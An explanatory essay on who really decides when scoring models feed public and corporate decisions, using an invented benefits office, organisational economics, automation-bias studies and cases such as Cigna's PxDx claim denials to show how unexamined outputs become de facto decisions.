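# Decision rights in AI-assisted decisions: who decides, how far to trust the system, and what happens when it is wrong

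## What decision rights are and how a model's output reaches a decision

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular decision and have it carried out. A caseworker may hold the right to suspend a benefit, and a loan officer the right to refuse credit. Many organisations now give these decision-makers a computer model's output (a score, rank, flag or recommendation) to work with. An organisation that uses a system in this way is its deployer, as distinct from the developer that built it. Deployers commonly tell the public that a person makes the final decision, and often that is true. But when nobody examines an output before it takes effect, the output is a de facto decision, whatever the rules say.

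According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, for review, and the department says that staff will make all the decisions. Whether that is true depends on who has authority to stop a payment and on what that person is given and when, so it can't be judged from the model alone.

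### Formal and real authority

The theory of decision rights comes from the economics of organisations. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action". On their account, a person has power only if their decision will take effect. If an official writes "keep paying" in a file but the payment system stops the money anyway, the official has no decision right in this sense. The word "right" does not imply moral approval here, since a person can hold a decision right whether or not they ought to.

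Jensen and Meckling argue that organisations hand decision rights down the hierarchy because some knowledge is hard to pass on. A machine operator's knowledge of one machine's quirks, for example, is harder to communicate than prices and quantities. An organisation can either send the knowledge to the person who decides or give the authority to the person who knows. The drawback of delegation is that people lower down have aims of their own, so somebody must check on them. The best place for a decision right is the level at which the gain from better information just offsets the added losses from diverging aims.

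A scoring model passes knowledge from thousands of past cases to a caseworker who has never seen them by condensing it into one number. It is much worse at passing on the occasional specific fact. Jensen and Meckling observe that after an error, the missing fact often seems as if it would have been easy to pass on, but someone would have had to know beforehand that it would matter. For example, a fact may be missing because nobody thought to create a data field for it.

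Few people in a large organisation control every step of a decision. Following Fama and Jensen, Jensen and Meckling separate the rights to initiate and implement a decision from the rights to ratify and monitor it. When an office introduces a model, the model's output typically initiates the decision by flagging a case, and a member of staff keeps the right to ratify it.

Holding that right does not guarantee control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and the effective control over decisions real authority, and presents a mathematical model of how one person can have the first while another has the second. In the model, a superior has the formal right to choose a project, and a subordinate investigates the options and recommends one. The superior can investigate too, which takes time. She becomes informed with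 probability E, and the subordinate becomes informed with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project that suits her best. If she is not, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind choice would probably turn out worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. If the superior is informed in one case out of five and the subordinate is always informed, the subordinate has real authority in 80% of cases.

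In this model, a superior gains from rubber-stamping her subordinate's proposals as long as their aims do not conflict too much, so doing so is not laziness. Overload and urgency make rubber-stamping more frequent because they leave her less time to gather information. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who take no interest until the annual report arrives and then usually have to approve it.

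The theory fits software imperfectly because its subordinate is a person with a career and private interests, which a scoring model doesn't have. The part about information still applies. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) add an AI to the same framework and derive that the person puts less effort into learning about the options as the AI improves.

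Authority can also shift without any change to the software. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, imagine a system that recommends how to divide up work. In one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations become default assignments, and an employee who wants to override one must justify doing so. Yasseri and colleagues therefore distinguish authority, which comes from the organisation's rules and can require staff to follow a system they distrust, from trust in the system's reliability and from reliance on its output.

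### A benefits office in numbers

The numbers from here on come from an invented benefits office. It handles 20,000 claims a year, of which 400 are faulty, meaning the office should not be paying them as they stand. Its model flags 1,000 claims and recommends suspending payment on each. Of these, 280 are faulty and 720 are sound.

| | Faulty | Sound | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |
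| Not flagged | 120 | 18,880 | 19,000 |
| All claims | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |

Each year the office has 720 false positives, which are sound claims wrongly flagged, and 120 false negatives, which are faulty claims wrongly passed. The model classifies 95.8% of claims correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly. Only 28% of the flags are correct, so a flagged claim is more likely to be sound than faulty. The flags are still useful, because a flagged claim has a 28% chance of being faulty, compared with 2% for claims overall, and the model finds 70% of the faulty claims by flagging only 5% of the caseload.

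A wrongful suspension costs €2,000, and a missed faulty claim costs €3,000. A full review of one claim costs €40 and takes 45 minutes. Reviewers have 250 hours a year for this work, enough for 333 full reviews.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 30% of the claims that a well-calibrated model scores at 30% turn out to be faulty. If the office's model is well calibrated, its scores average 28% for the 1,000 flagged claims and about 0.6% for the other 19,000. Good calibration does not make a model useful, since one that scored every claim at 2% would be perfectly calibrated in this office but would not help anyone find a faulty claim. Without calibration, a reviewer can use the scores to rank claims but not as probabilities.

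### One claim, from data to appeal

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre for information systems, describes a decision as "not a single moment of choice". In the benefits office, a decision is a chain of steps: data, score, threshold, recommendation, human action, effect and appeal. Suppose a claimant has a valid claim but their employer reports wages a month late.

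The office's records show no wages for a month in which she declared some, and this mismatch goes into the model. People chose which records to use and whether to check them against other records, and that choice can introduce a harmful error before the model produces a score. HMRC, the UK tax authority, stopped child benefit for families because its data wrongly showed that they had emigrated. A check against payroll records might have shown that a parent was still working in the UK. HMRC was short of experienced staff and had removed that check, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026), which reports findings by the National Audit Office, the public spending auditor.

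The model turns the claimant's data into a score, here 30%. What such a score measures and how much of it staff see are also design choices. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a tool for workers who handle calls to the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, in the United States. For each child involved in a call, two models estimate the probability of a placement outside the home and the probability of another call. The tool converts each estimate into a whole number from 1 to 20, according to which twentieth of the distribution it falls in, and shows the worker only the highest number across both models and all the children. A call about four children produces eight numbers, of which the worker sees one. Using an average instead could rank the same families differently, and using the maximum gives a larger family more chances of a high score.

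To turn a score of 30% into a decision, the office needs a threshold, the score above which it treats a claim differently. The model does not supply one. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) shows how a single fixed model can be used with several thresholds, each with a different balance between missed high-risk cases, the number of interventions and disparities between groups. Developers often set the threshold at 50%. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls this a convention that is well motivated if both kinds of error do equal harm and the prediction model is correctly specified.

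The threshold should change when the harms differ, and *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) calculates the change for donated kidneys. The choice is whether to keep a kidney in the regular sequence of offers or route it outside that sequence. Wrongly keeping it costs 1 unit, and wrongly routing it out costs β units. If p is the probability that the kidney belongs in the sequence, keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p, and routing it out has an expected cost of βp. The threshold is where these costs are equal, at p = 1/(1 + β). It is the familiar 50% when β is 1 and rises to 67% when β is 0.5. A person has to set β, because it is a judgement about harm.

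Often nobody chooses the threshold openly. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) notes that organisations may set it after training to suit their resources, such as how many cases fraud investigators can handle. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) describes practitioners who go by predictive performance alone and ignore capacity. The invented office must have done something similar, since its threshold flags three cases for every one that its staff have time to review in full.

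Because 30% is above the threshold, the reviewer's screen shows "suspend payment". The same score could have led to "ask for payslips", because policy rather than statistics determines which action the system recommends. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, draws a related distinction between the evidence an AI system provides, the action it recommends and the confidence it reports, and argues against combining them into one measure of trust.

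The verb also affects what an organisation can truthfully tell the public. In October 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions said in a written answer that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). In November, news followed of its trial to select claims for review. The two are compatible because a review is not a fraud investigation, but a claimant cannot learn from either what being selected will mean for her.

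The UK Home Office relied on a distinction of this sort to defend a tool it used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels. Nationality was one factor in the sorting, and the risk level affected how closely officers scrutinised an application. When a migrants' welfare organisation and a law firm challenged the tool, the Home Office answered that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them" (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). The tool could still affect decisions, because an officer who looks harder at some nationalities will tend to find more reasons to refuse them, even if the officer signs every refusal. The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool before a court could hear the case. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines such multi-stage processes under European data protection law. In a review of the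 article for Jotwell, an online law journal, Mireille Hildebrandt suggests that the most significant difficulty may be the law's focus on the last decision in the chain, since earlier automated steps shape the choices open to whoever makes it.

The benefits office reviewer can now confirm the suspension or override the recommendation, and the claimant's payslips would settle the matter. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which concerns research teams, treats human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence, request further checks and actually override the recommendation. Formally, the reviewer can do all three. But 250 hours for 1,000 flags leaves 15 minutes each, a third of the time a full review takes. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a study of AI advice to managers, points out that a system can gain real authority by proposing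 the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep the formal sign-off. A screen with buttons for "suspend" and "do not suspend", but none for "ask for payslips", narrows the reviewer's choice in this way.

The next step is the effect, when the money stops. If payment continues until the reviewer confirms, a slow review costs the office a little. If the system suspends payment at once and the reviewer looks later, the claimant goes without money in the meantime, and the reviewer can no longer decide whether to suspend payment, only whether to restore it. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis of the same arrangement between people, a superior who can reverse a decision only afterwards, and loses something by doing so, reverses it only when the loss from leaving it alone is large.

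The claimant can appeal, but that will help her only if someone with the authority to restore the payment looks at facts the model lacked. The staff she reaches first may not have that authority. Interviews in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI at work, describe finance workers who had to explain decisions to customers although the system had the authority to make them. Appeals also give the office a skewed picture of its errors, because some of the 720 claimants whose claims were wrongly flagged may complain, but hardly any of the 120 whose faulty claims passed will report the mistake.

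### What the decision record has to answer

With so many choices along the chain, "a caseworker makes the final decision" settles very little. A decision record is the document in which the deployer commits itself before it starts to use the system. It answers three questions:

- Who decides? The record names the decision-maker, meaning the person or post with authority to settle the case, and states whether payment continues until that person has acted.
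- How far does the office trust the output? A score of 30% might justify a suspension, a request for payslips or no action at all, and the record states which.
- What follows from an error? Somebody has to restore the payment, bear the €2,000 and find out whether other claimants have suffered the same mistake.

The familiar sentence about the caseworker covers only who decides, and does so vaguely, without specifying a post. The claimant with the late wages could not tell from it whether her money stops today or only after someone has seen her payslips.

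## Why outputs that nobody examines become decisions

A reviewer with full formal authority to change an output can still let it through unread. Several separate pressures make this more likely, and relieving one may leave the others in place.

### What a check costs and what it returns

Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss that a correction would avoid, and c the cost of a check. A check that always finds any error saves p × L on average, so it is worth making only when p × L is greater than c, or equivalently when p is greater than c/L.

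Of the 19,000 claims a year that the benefits office's model does not flag, 120 are faulty, or about 0.63%. Missing a faulty claim costs €3,000, so the expected loss is about €19 per unflagged claim, while a full review costs €40. Reviewing them all would cost €760,000 and save €360,000, so the office pays every one unexamined. In practice, the absence of a flag has become a decision to pay, and that decision is wrong 120 times a year even though nobody has been careless.

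The break-even error rate here is 40/3,000, or 1.33%, and near that rate a better model can lead the office to pay more faulty claims. Suppose an older model leaves 1.4% of the 19,000 claims faulty, or 266. Each review then saves €42 on average, so the office reviews everything and catches all 266. A newer model leaves 1.3% faulty, or 247 claims. A review now saves only €39, less than the €40 it costs, so the office stops reviewing and pays all 247. The office is €19,000 better off than if it had kept reviewing.

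The jump is so abrupt because the example treats a check as all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, lets the worker choose how long to look, with each extra minute less likely to reveal a defect. A worker who knows the error rate then shortens her checks as the model improves, just enough that the same share of her finished work is defective. The finished work gets better only once the error rate is so low that she no longer checks at all. In Lijo's example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to put right if it slips through. Below an error rate of about 0.85%, checking takes more time than it saves. It would take 352 checked drafts in a row without a defect to establish with 95% confidence that a model is that good, so anyone who stops checking after a few dozen good drafts is guessing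 that the error rate is low enough.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. This suggests that people roughly weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake. If so, a mistaken belief about the error rate should do a lot of damage. Lijo tested this, though only with an AI system as the reviewer. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

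### When someone else bears the loss

Flagged claims are worth reviewing in full. Because 72% of flags are wrong and a wrongful suspension costs €2,000, a €40 review saves an average of €1,440, before its own cost, compared with confirming the suspension unread.

The reviewer may not find the check worthwhile, because most of the loss falls on the claimant and the office's budget. If she bears only a share s of the loss, she checks when s × p × L exceeds what the check costs her. Suppose a wrongful suspension brings her only an occasional reprimand, which she minds as much as losing 1% of the €2,000. A review is then worth €14.40 to her. If 45 minutes of concentration costs her the equivalent of €40, she skips the review, and the office forgoes a net saving of €1,400. She would have to bear at least 2.8% of the loss for checking to be worthwhile.

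*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that paying reviewers for accuracy becomes more and more expensive as the system improves. A reviewer's effort changes the result only when the output is wrong. If errors fall from one output in ten to one in a hundred, her effort matters a tenth as often, so a bonus for correct results must be ten times as large to motivate the same effort. For simple bonuses of this kind, the required payment grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. Yin and colleagues show that more elaborate rules, including rewards for overall accuracy, may slow that growth but cannot stop it, as long as pay depends only on accuracy. Their solution is to plant known errors among the cases.

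The proof builds on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a rational manager might respond by relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or by preferring a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

Both analyses assume that reviewers weigh only pay against effort. A conscientious reviewer would need less pay to motivate her, but if the system were very accurate, she too would spend most of her effort confirming correct outputs.

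### Too little time

The benefits office has time to review only a third of its flags in full. Spending 45 minutes on an unflagged claim saves about €19 but uses time that would have saved €1,440 if spent reviewing a flag. Even if reviewers spend every hour on flags, 667 recommended suspensions go without a full review. If these all take effect, about 480 will be wrong, at a cost of €960,000.

*Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer with a queue of AI drafts. She does not read drafts whose apparent risk of error is below a cut-off. As the queue grows, her time becomes more valuable and the cut-off rises, so more drafts pass unread. She also spends less effort on the drafts above it. An influx of high-risk drafts therefore reduces the scrutiny of medium-risk ones.

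A more accurate system can still make more errors in total if it also brings in more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has made them easier to produce. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. Bonuses would not solve this, because even motivated supervisors have limited time.

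The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model may rubber-stamp proposals because she is overloaded, but also because she has little to gain from investigating. Suppose her best project is worth B to her, and the one her subordinate prefers is worth a fraction α of B to her on average. If he knows the options with probability e, becoming informed is worth (1 − αe) × B to her. When he is always informed and α is 0.9, investigating can add only 10% of B. She therefore investigates less when her subordinate is capable and has similar aims.

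In the model, it is rational for her to approve blindly because an informed subordinate's proposal is never worse for her than doing nothing. The benefits office's flags don't meet that condition. Confirming a suspension unread costs the office €1,440 on average, while refusing it unread costs €840 (28% of €3,000). A reviewer who didn't read the cases and cared only about the office's losses would therefore refuse every suspension. If reviewers confirm them instead, lack of time can't be the whole explanation.

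### The output as the default

Any office with more cases than hours needs a rule for the cases that nobody reaches. Usually the rule is that the output stands.

*Recruitment rewired*, a 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. They used tools that score candidates on written answers, games or interviews. Most believed that the tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected people by hand. The ICO concluded that many of the employers were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

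The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated even though a person clicked the button, much as the EU's Court of Justice treated credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. One hiring round can therefore include human decisions about candidates scored green and automated decisions about those scored red.

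Reds get so little attention because reviewing them takes a lot of time and the employer has little to lose by skipping it. ICO's *Key findings* describes a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 833 hours. The company also loses little by rejecting a good candidate when it has plenty of others, so L is small for the employer even if it is large for the candidate. The ICO saw the conflict between efficiency and human involvement most clearly when employers were rejecting people.

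The ICO's report is good evidence of how a review turns into a formality, but it cannot show what share of employers have this problem. The ICO did not carry out an audit, and it examined processes rather than what happened to candidates. Employers who volunteer may also differ from those who don't. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

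Requiring a signature on every case does not stop unexamined outputs from becoming decisions. The American health insurer Cigna uses software called PxDx to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two do not match, a doctor signs the refusal. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a patient's file in that time, so if the figure is right, the software's output settled these claims.

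Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that it had rejected claims without the individual examination that state law requires. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that the company called the suit "baseless" and said it wrongly assumed that every claim goes through the PxDx software, when only a small subset of services do. That part of the reply does not address how long doctors spend on the claims that PxDx handles.

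In March 2025 the judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, but let part of the suit proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026, leaving two, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month the parties were still gathering evidence, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the plaintiffs file their brief for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients, by 29 October. The existing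 schedule put the trial in November 2027, and no court had yet decided whether the doctors' sign-offs were lawful.

### Blame for departing from the output

A reviewer who follows a wrong output can blame the system, but if she overrides a correct one, she has to explain herself.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) measured this difference in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They gave 2,000 US adults, acting as mock jurors, one of four accounts of a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

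Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked more than 1,300 US adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of each case, but in the brain-bleed case 73% sided with the patient if an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%.

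Whether a difference of this size would change a reviewer's behaviour depends on how often she expects the output to be wrong. In the brain-bleed case, erring against the AI was about 1.5 times as risky as erring with it. At that ratio, a reviewer who wanted only to avoid blame would follow an output until she thought it had a 60% chance of being wrong. The benefits office's flags are wrong 72% of the time, so she would still override them. She would confirm them only if a mistaken override brought more than 2.6 times as much blame as a mistaken suspension.

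Some offices may well reach that ratio. If a reviewer lets a flagged claim continue and it proves faulty, the file shows the warning and her name. A wrongful suspension may look like the system's mistake, and if the claimant never complains, nobody will notice it. But the jury studies can't settle what happens inside an office, because their participants were members of the public who read short written cases and did not deliberate.

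### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time and nothing to fear may follow a wrong output without checking it adequately. This tendency is called automation bias, and researchers usually test for it by giving people wrong outputs.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then six weeks later interpreted the same 60 with a commercial system that marks suspicious regions. The researchers chose cases on which the system was wrong unusually often, including 14 cancers that it missed. The median share of those 14 cancers that readers caught fell from 71% without the system to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations on these images with the system.

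Readers did better with AI, however, on healthy cases that the system wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked an abnormality without AI and only two did with it. So the readers did not simply agree with the system, and the harm came in cases where it marked nothing. The benefits office's 120 faulty but unflagged claims are comparable to those cases. Every reader saw the cases without AI first, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second reading, but a second reading seems unlikely to explain so many more missed cancers.

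Less experienced readers can also be vulnerable to false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The share did not change among very experienced readers. Each figure is based on only 30 ratings.

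AI training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

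A person can also judge a case correctly and still act on a wrong output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee doctors on breast images accompanied by wrong AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they put in the right diagnostic category, the trainees still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. This matters for decision rights because the action is what affects the patient, and a log of the trainees' own assessments would have missed these changes.

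*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the earlier experiment that found the largest effects, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

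These experiments make systems fail far more often than a good one would in use. A reader who relaxes because a system is nearly always right may be making the reasonable trade-off between effort and risk described earlier, even if she then misses the errors the experiment introduces. Deference can also improve accuracy overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 when it was wrong. On those figures, participants gained overall as long as the AI was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost more from wrong feedback, the break-even point was about 42%.

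Deference does not appear in every study. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. Statistical analysis could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The trial is closer to ordinary practice than the laboratory studies, but this comparison did not test how physicians responded to deliberately wrong advice.

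### Good advice that people ignore

People also under-use systems that outperform them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, either with or without a large language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it missed most of the possible improvement. One proposed explanation is that they lacked skill and experience in prompting the model, according to *Tool to Teammate*, a later trial prompted by this result.

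Earlier psychology experiments also had mixed results. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) contrasts work by Dietvorst and colleagues with work by Logg and colleagues. Dietvorst's participants avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, whereas Logg's gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Hill also cites a synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together do not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone.

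People can both over-rely on a system and under-use it, because both errors come from failing to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. A reviewer who approves everything leaves accuracy at 90%. One who overrides a fifth of the outputs at random to show her independence has real authority over the result, but she lowers accuracy to 74%.

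### Loss of skill

A reviewer needs skill to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and relying on the system can weaken that skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may account for some of the fall.

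*The Institutional Window* (2026) models how such a decline could happen. In the model, workers learn when the AI fails on a case they are actively engaged in, and they lose skill when they leave cases to the AI. If π is the AI's failure rate, φ the rate of learning and γ the rate of forgetting, workers must engage actively with at least γ/(φπ + γ) of cases to keep their skill. If φ is ten times γ, that share is 50% when the AI fails in one case out of ten, and 91% when it fails in one out of a hundred. A more reliable system gives people fewer failures to learn from, so they need more practice. The paper estimates that radiologists would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the AI.

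These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. *The Institutional Window* also considers workers who learn something from checking a correct output. It finds that the required share still rises as the AI improves, unless such a check teaches as much as a failure, but the rise can be very small. If the check teaches half as much, the required share in the same example rises from about 15% to 17%. Whether reviewers keep their skill may therefore depend less on how often the system fails than on whether they work through the case themselves when it is right.

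## Finding the point of decision and naming who decides

An organisation can find where outputs go unexamined in its own work by taking a real case and working backwards from what happened to the person affected. At each step, it asks whether whoever acted there had seen anything about the case besides the output, and whether they could have changed the result. The point of decision is the last step before the effect on the person at which both answers are yes. If no step qualifies, the output was a de facto decision.

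### Tracing a suspended claim

The claimant whose employer reports wages late was not paid because the payment system listed her claim as suspended. A reviewer had confirmed the suspension and had the authority to refuse it, but according to the case log she opened only the screen with the score and the recommendation. The decision therefore traces back to the threshold, which a manager set a year earlier without seeing this claim. Before that there is only the model and its data, so the manager was the last person whose choice affected the outcome, though he has probably never thought of himself as deciding claims. Nobody with the power to keep the payment going had looked at the payslips.

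A payslip or a phone call with the claimant counts as information beyond the system's output. The system's explanation of its own score does not, because it draws on the same data and will usually repeat any mistake in the score. This test is separate from the law's own tests of human involvement, and it needs only the case log and a few conversations with staff. It should start from real cases rather than the official procedure, since the two can differ, as they did in the ICO's hiring example.

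Tracing one case is not enough, because cases reach their outcomes by different routes. If the benefits office's reviewers spend all 250 hours on full reviews, they decide 333 of the 1,000 flagged claims. The other 667 follow whatever default applies, and the office pays the 19,000 unflagged claims without looking at them. So "a caseworker makes the final decision" is true of 1.7% of the 20,000 claims.

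### Candidates whom nobody sees

People whom a system screens out early are easy to miss because they never reach the person who supposedly decides. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) examined a commercial hiring tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews applicants by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The researchers interviewed staff at the municipality and the developer, mapped the existing hiring process and worked out three ways to fit the tool into it.

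In the existing process, a recruiter and a hiring manager each score the CVs and then meet to agree a shortlist. Shortlisted candidates take a personality test and have an interview, and the hiring manager makes the final choice.

In the most limited version, the tool only collects applications and removes people who lack a mandatory qualification, and staff assess everyone else. In a more extensive version, the tool's scores replace the staff's own, so the shortlist meeting discusses a ranking of candidates whom nobody at the meeting has assessed. In the most extensive version, there is no meeting. Candidates above a cut-off go on to the test and interview, and the tool rejects the rest, "unseen by any human assessor".

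A hiring manager makes the final choice in all three versions, so the municipality could truthfully say that a human decides, whichever version it adopted. But in the deepest version, the manager chooses only among applicants who passed the tool's cut-off, and whoever set that cut-off has rejected the rest.

The developer sends a minority of candidates' answers to outside staff, who score them by hand, so "unseen" is slightly too strong. But those scorers cannot put anyone on a shortlist, and the tool did not show the municipality which candidates they had scored.

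Brännström and colleagues also list questions that people in each role need to be able to answer. The hiring manager, for example, needs to be able to answer "Can I take responsibility for this decision, given how it was reached?" She has the information to do so with the lightest version but not with the deepest, especially for candidates below the cut-off. These conclusions come from a map of the process drawn before the municipality had installed anything, so they show what each design would permit, not how many good candidates it would lose.

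Even the lightest version rejects some people before anyone has looked at their applications. If a driving licence is mandatory, for example, whoever made it mandatory made the decision to reject applicants without one.

### Defaults and time limits

The benefits office needs a rule for the 667 flagged claims that its reviewers cannot reach. Suspending them all would cost the €960,000 already calculated. Continuing to pay them would let about 187 faulty claims through, at a cost of €560,000. These defaults differ by €400,000 a year, but a programmer may have chosen between them simply by picking a setting during installation.

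Time limits can also determine the outcome of a case. Suppose the office gives claimants 14 days to send missing documents and closes the claim if nothing arrives. If the late-reporting employer also issues payslips late, this claimant will lose her benefit before her evidence exists. Tracing the decision in her case would lead to whoever set the 14-day limit.

Thresholds, mandatory requirements, defaults and time limits each settle many cases at once, so each needs a named owner.

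### Five roles

At least five roles need to be assigned: deciding cases, setting the threshold, maintaining the system, stopping it, and hearing appeals. These roles require different knowledge. Caseworkers know why a payslip might be late, managers know how many hours of review the budget covers, and technicians know when a data feed has changed. By Jensen and Meckling's reasoning, authority should be close to the knowledge it requires, which is a reason not to give all five roles to one post.

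Conflicts of interest are another reason to separate these roles. A manager with a savings target has a motive to keep a faulty system running. A reviewer who hears appeals against suspensions she imposed can uphold an appeal only by admitting a mistake. A small organisation may have to combine some roles, but whoever decided a case should not hear the appeal.

Maintaining the model can have the same effect as changing the threshold. If technicians retrain the model and its scores rise by a few points, the same threshold will flag more claims, so they need to warn the threshold's owner first.

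The right to stop the system is of little use if it depends on someone else's consent. The person who holds that right should be able to stop the system immediately, while restarting it can wait for a meeting.

### What the standard frameworks settle

RACI charts, common in project management, show who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. They suit maintenance, where a typical failure is that everyone assumes someone else is checking the data. They work less well for decisions, because "accountable" can mean either the person who has the power to change a result or the person who will have to explain it. In a benefits office, a manager might have that power while a caseworker has to explain the result.

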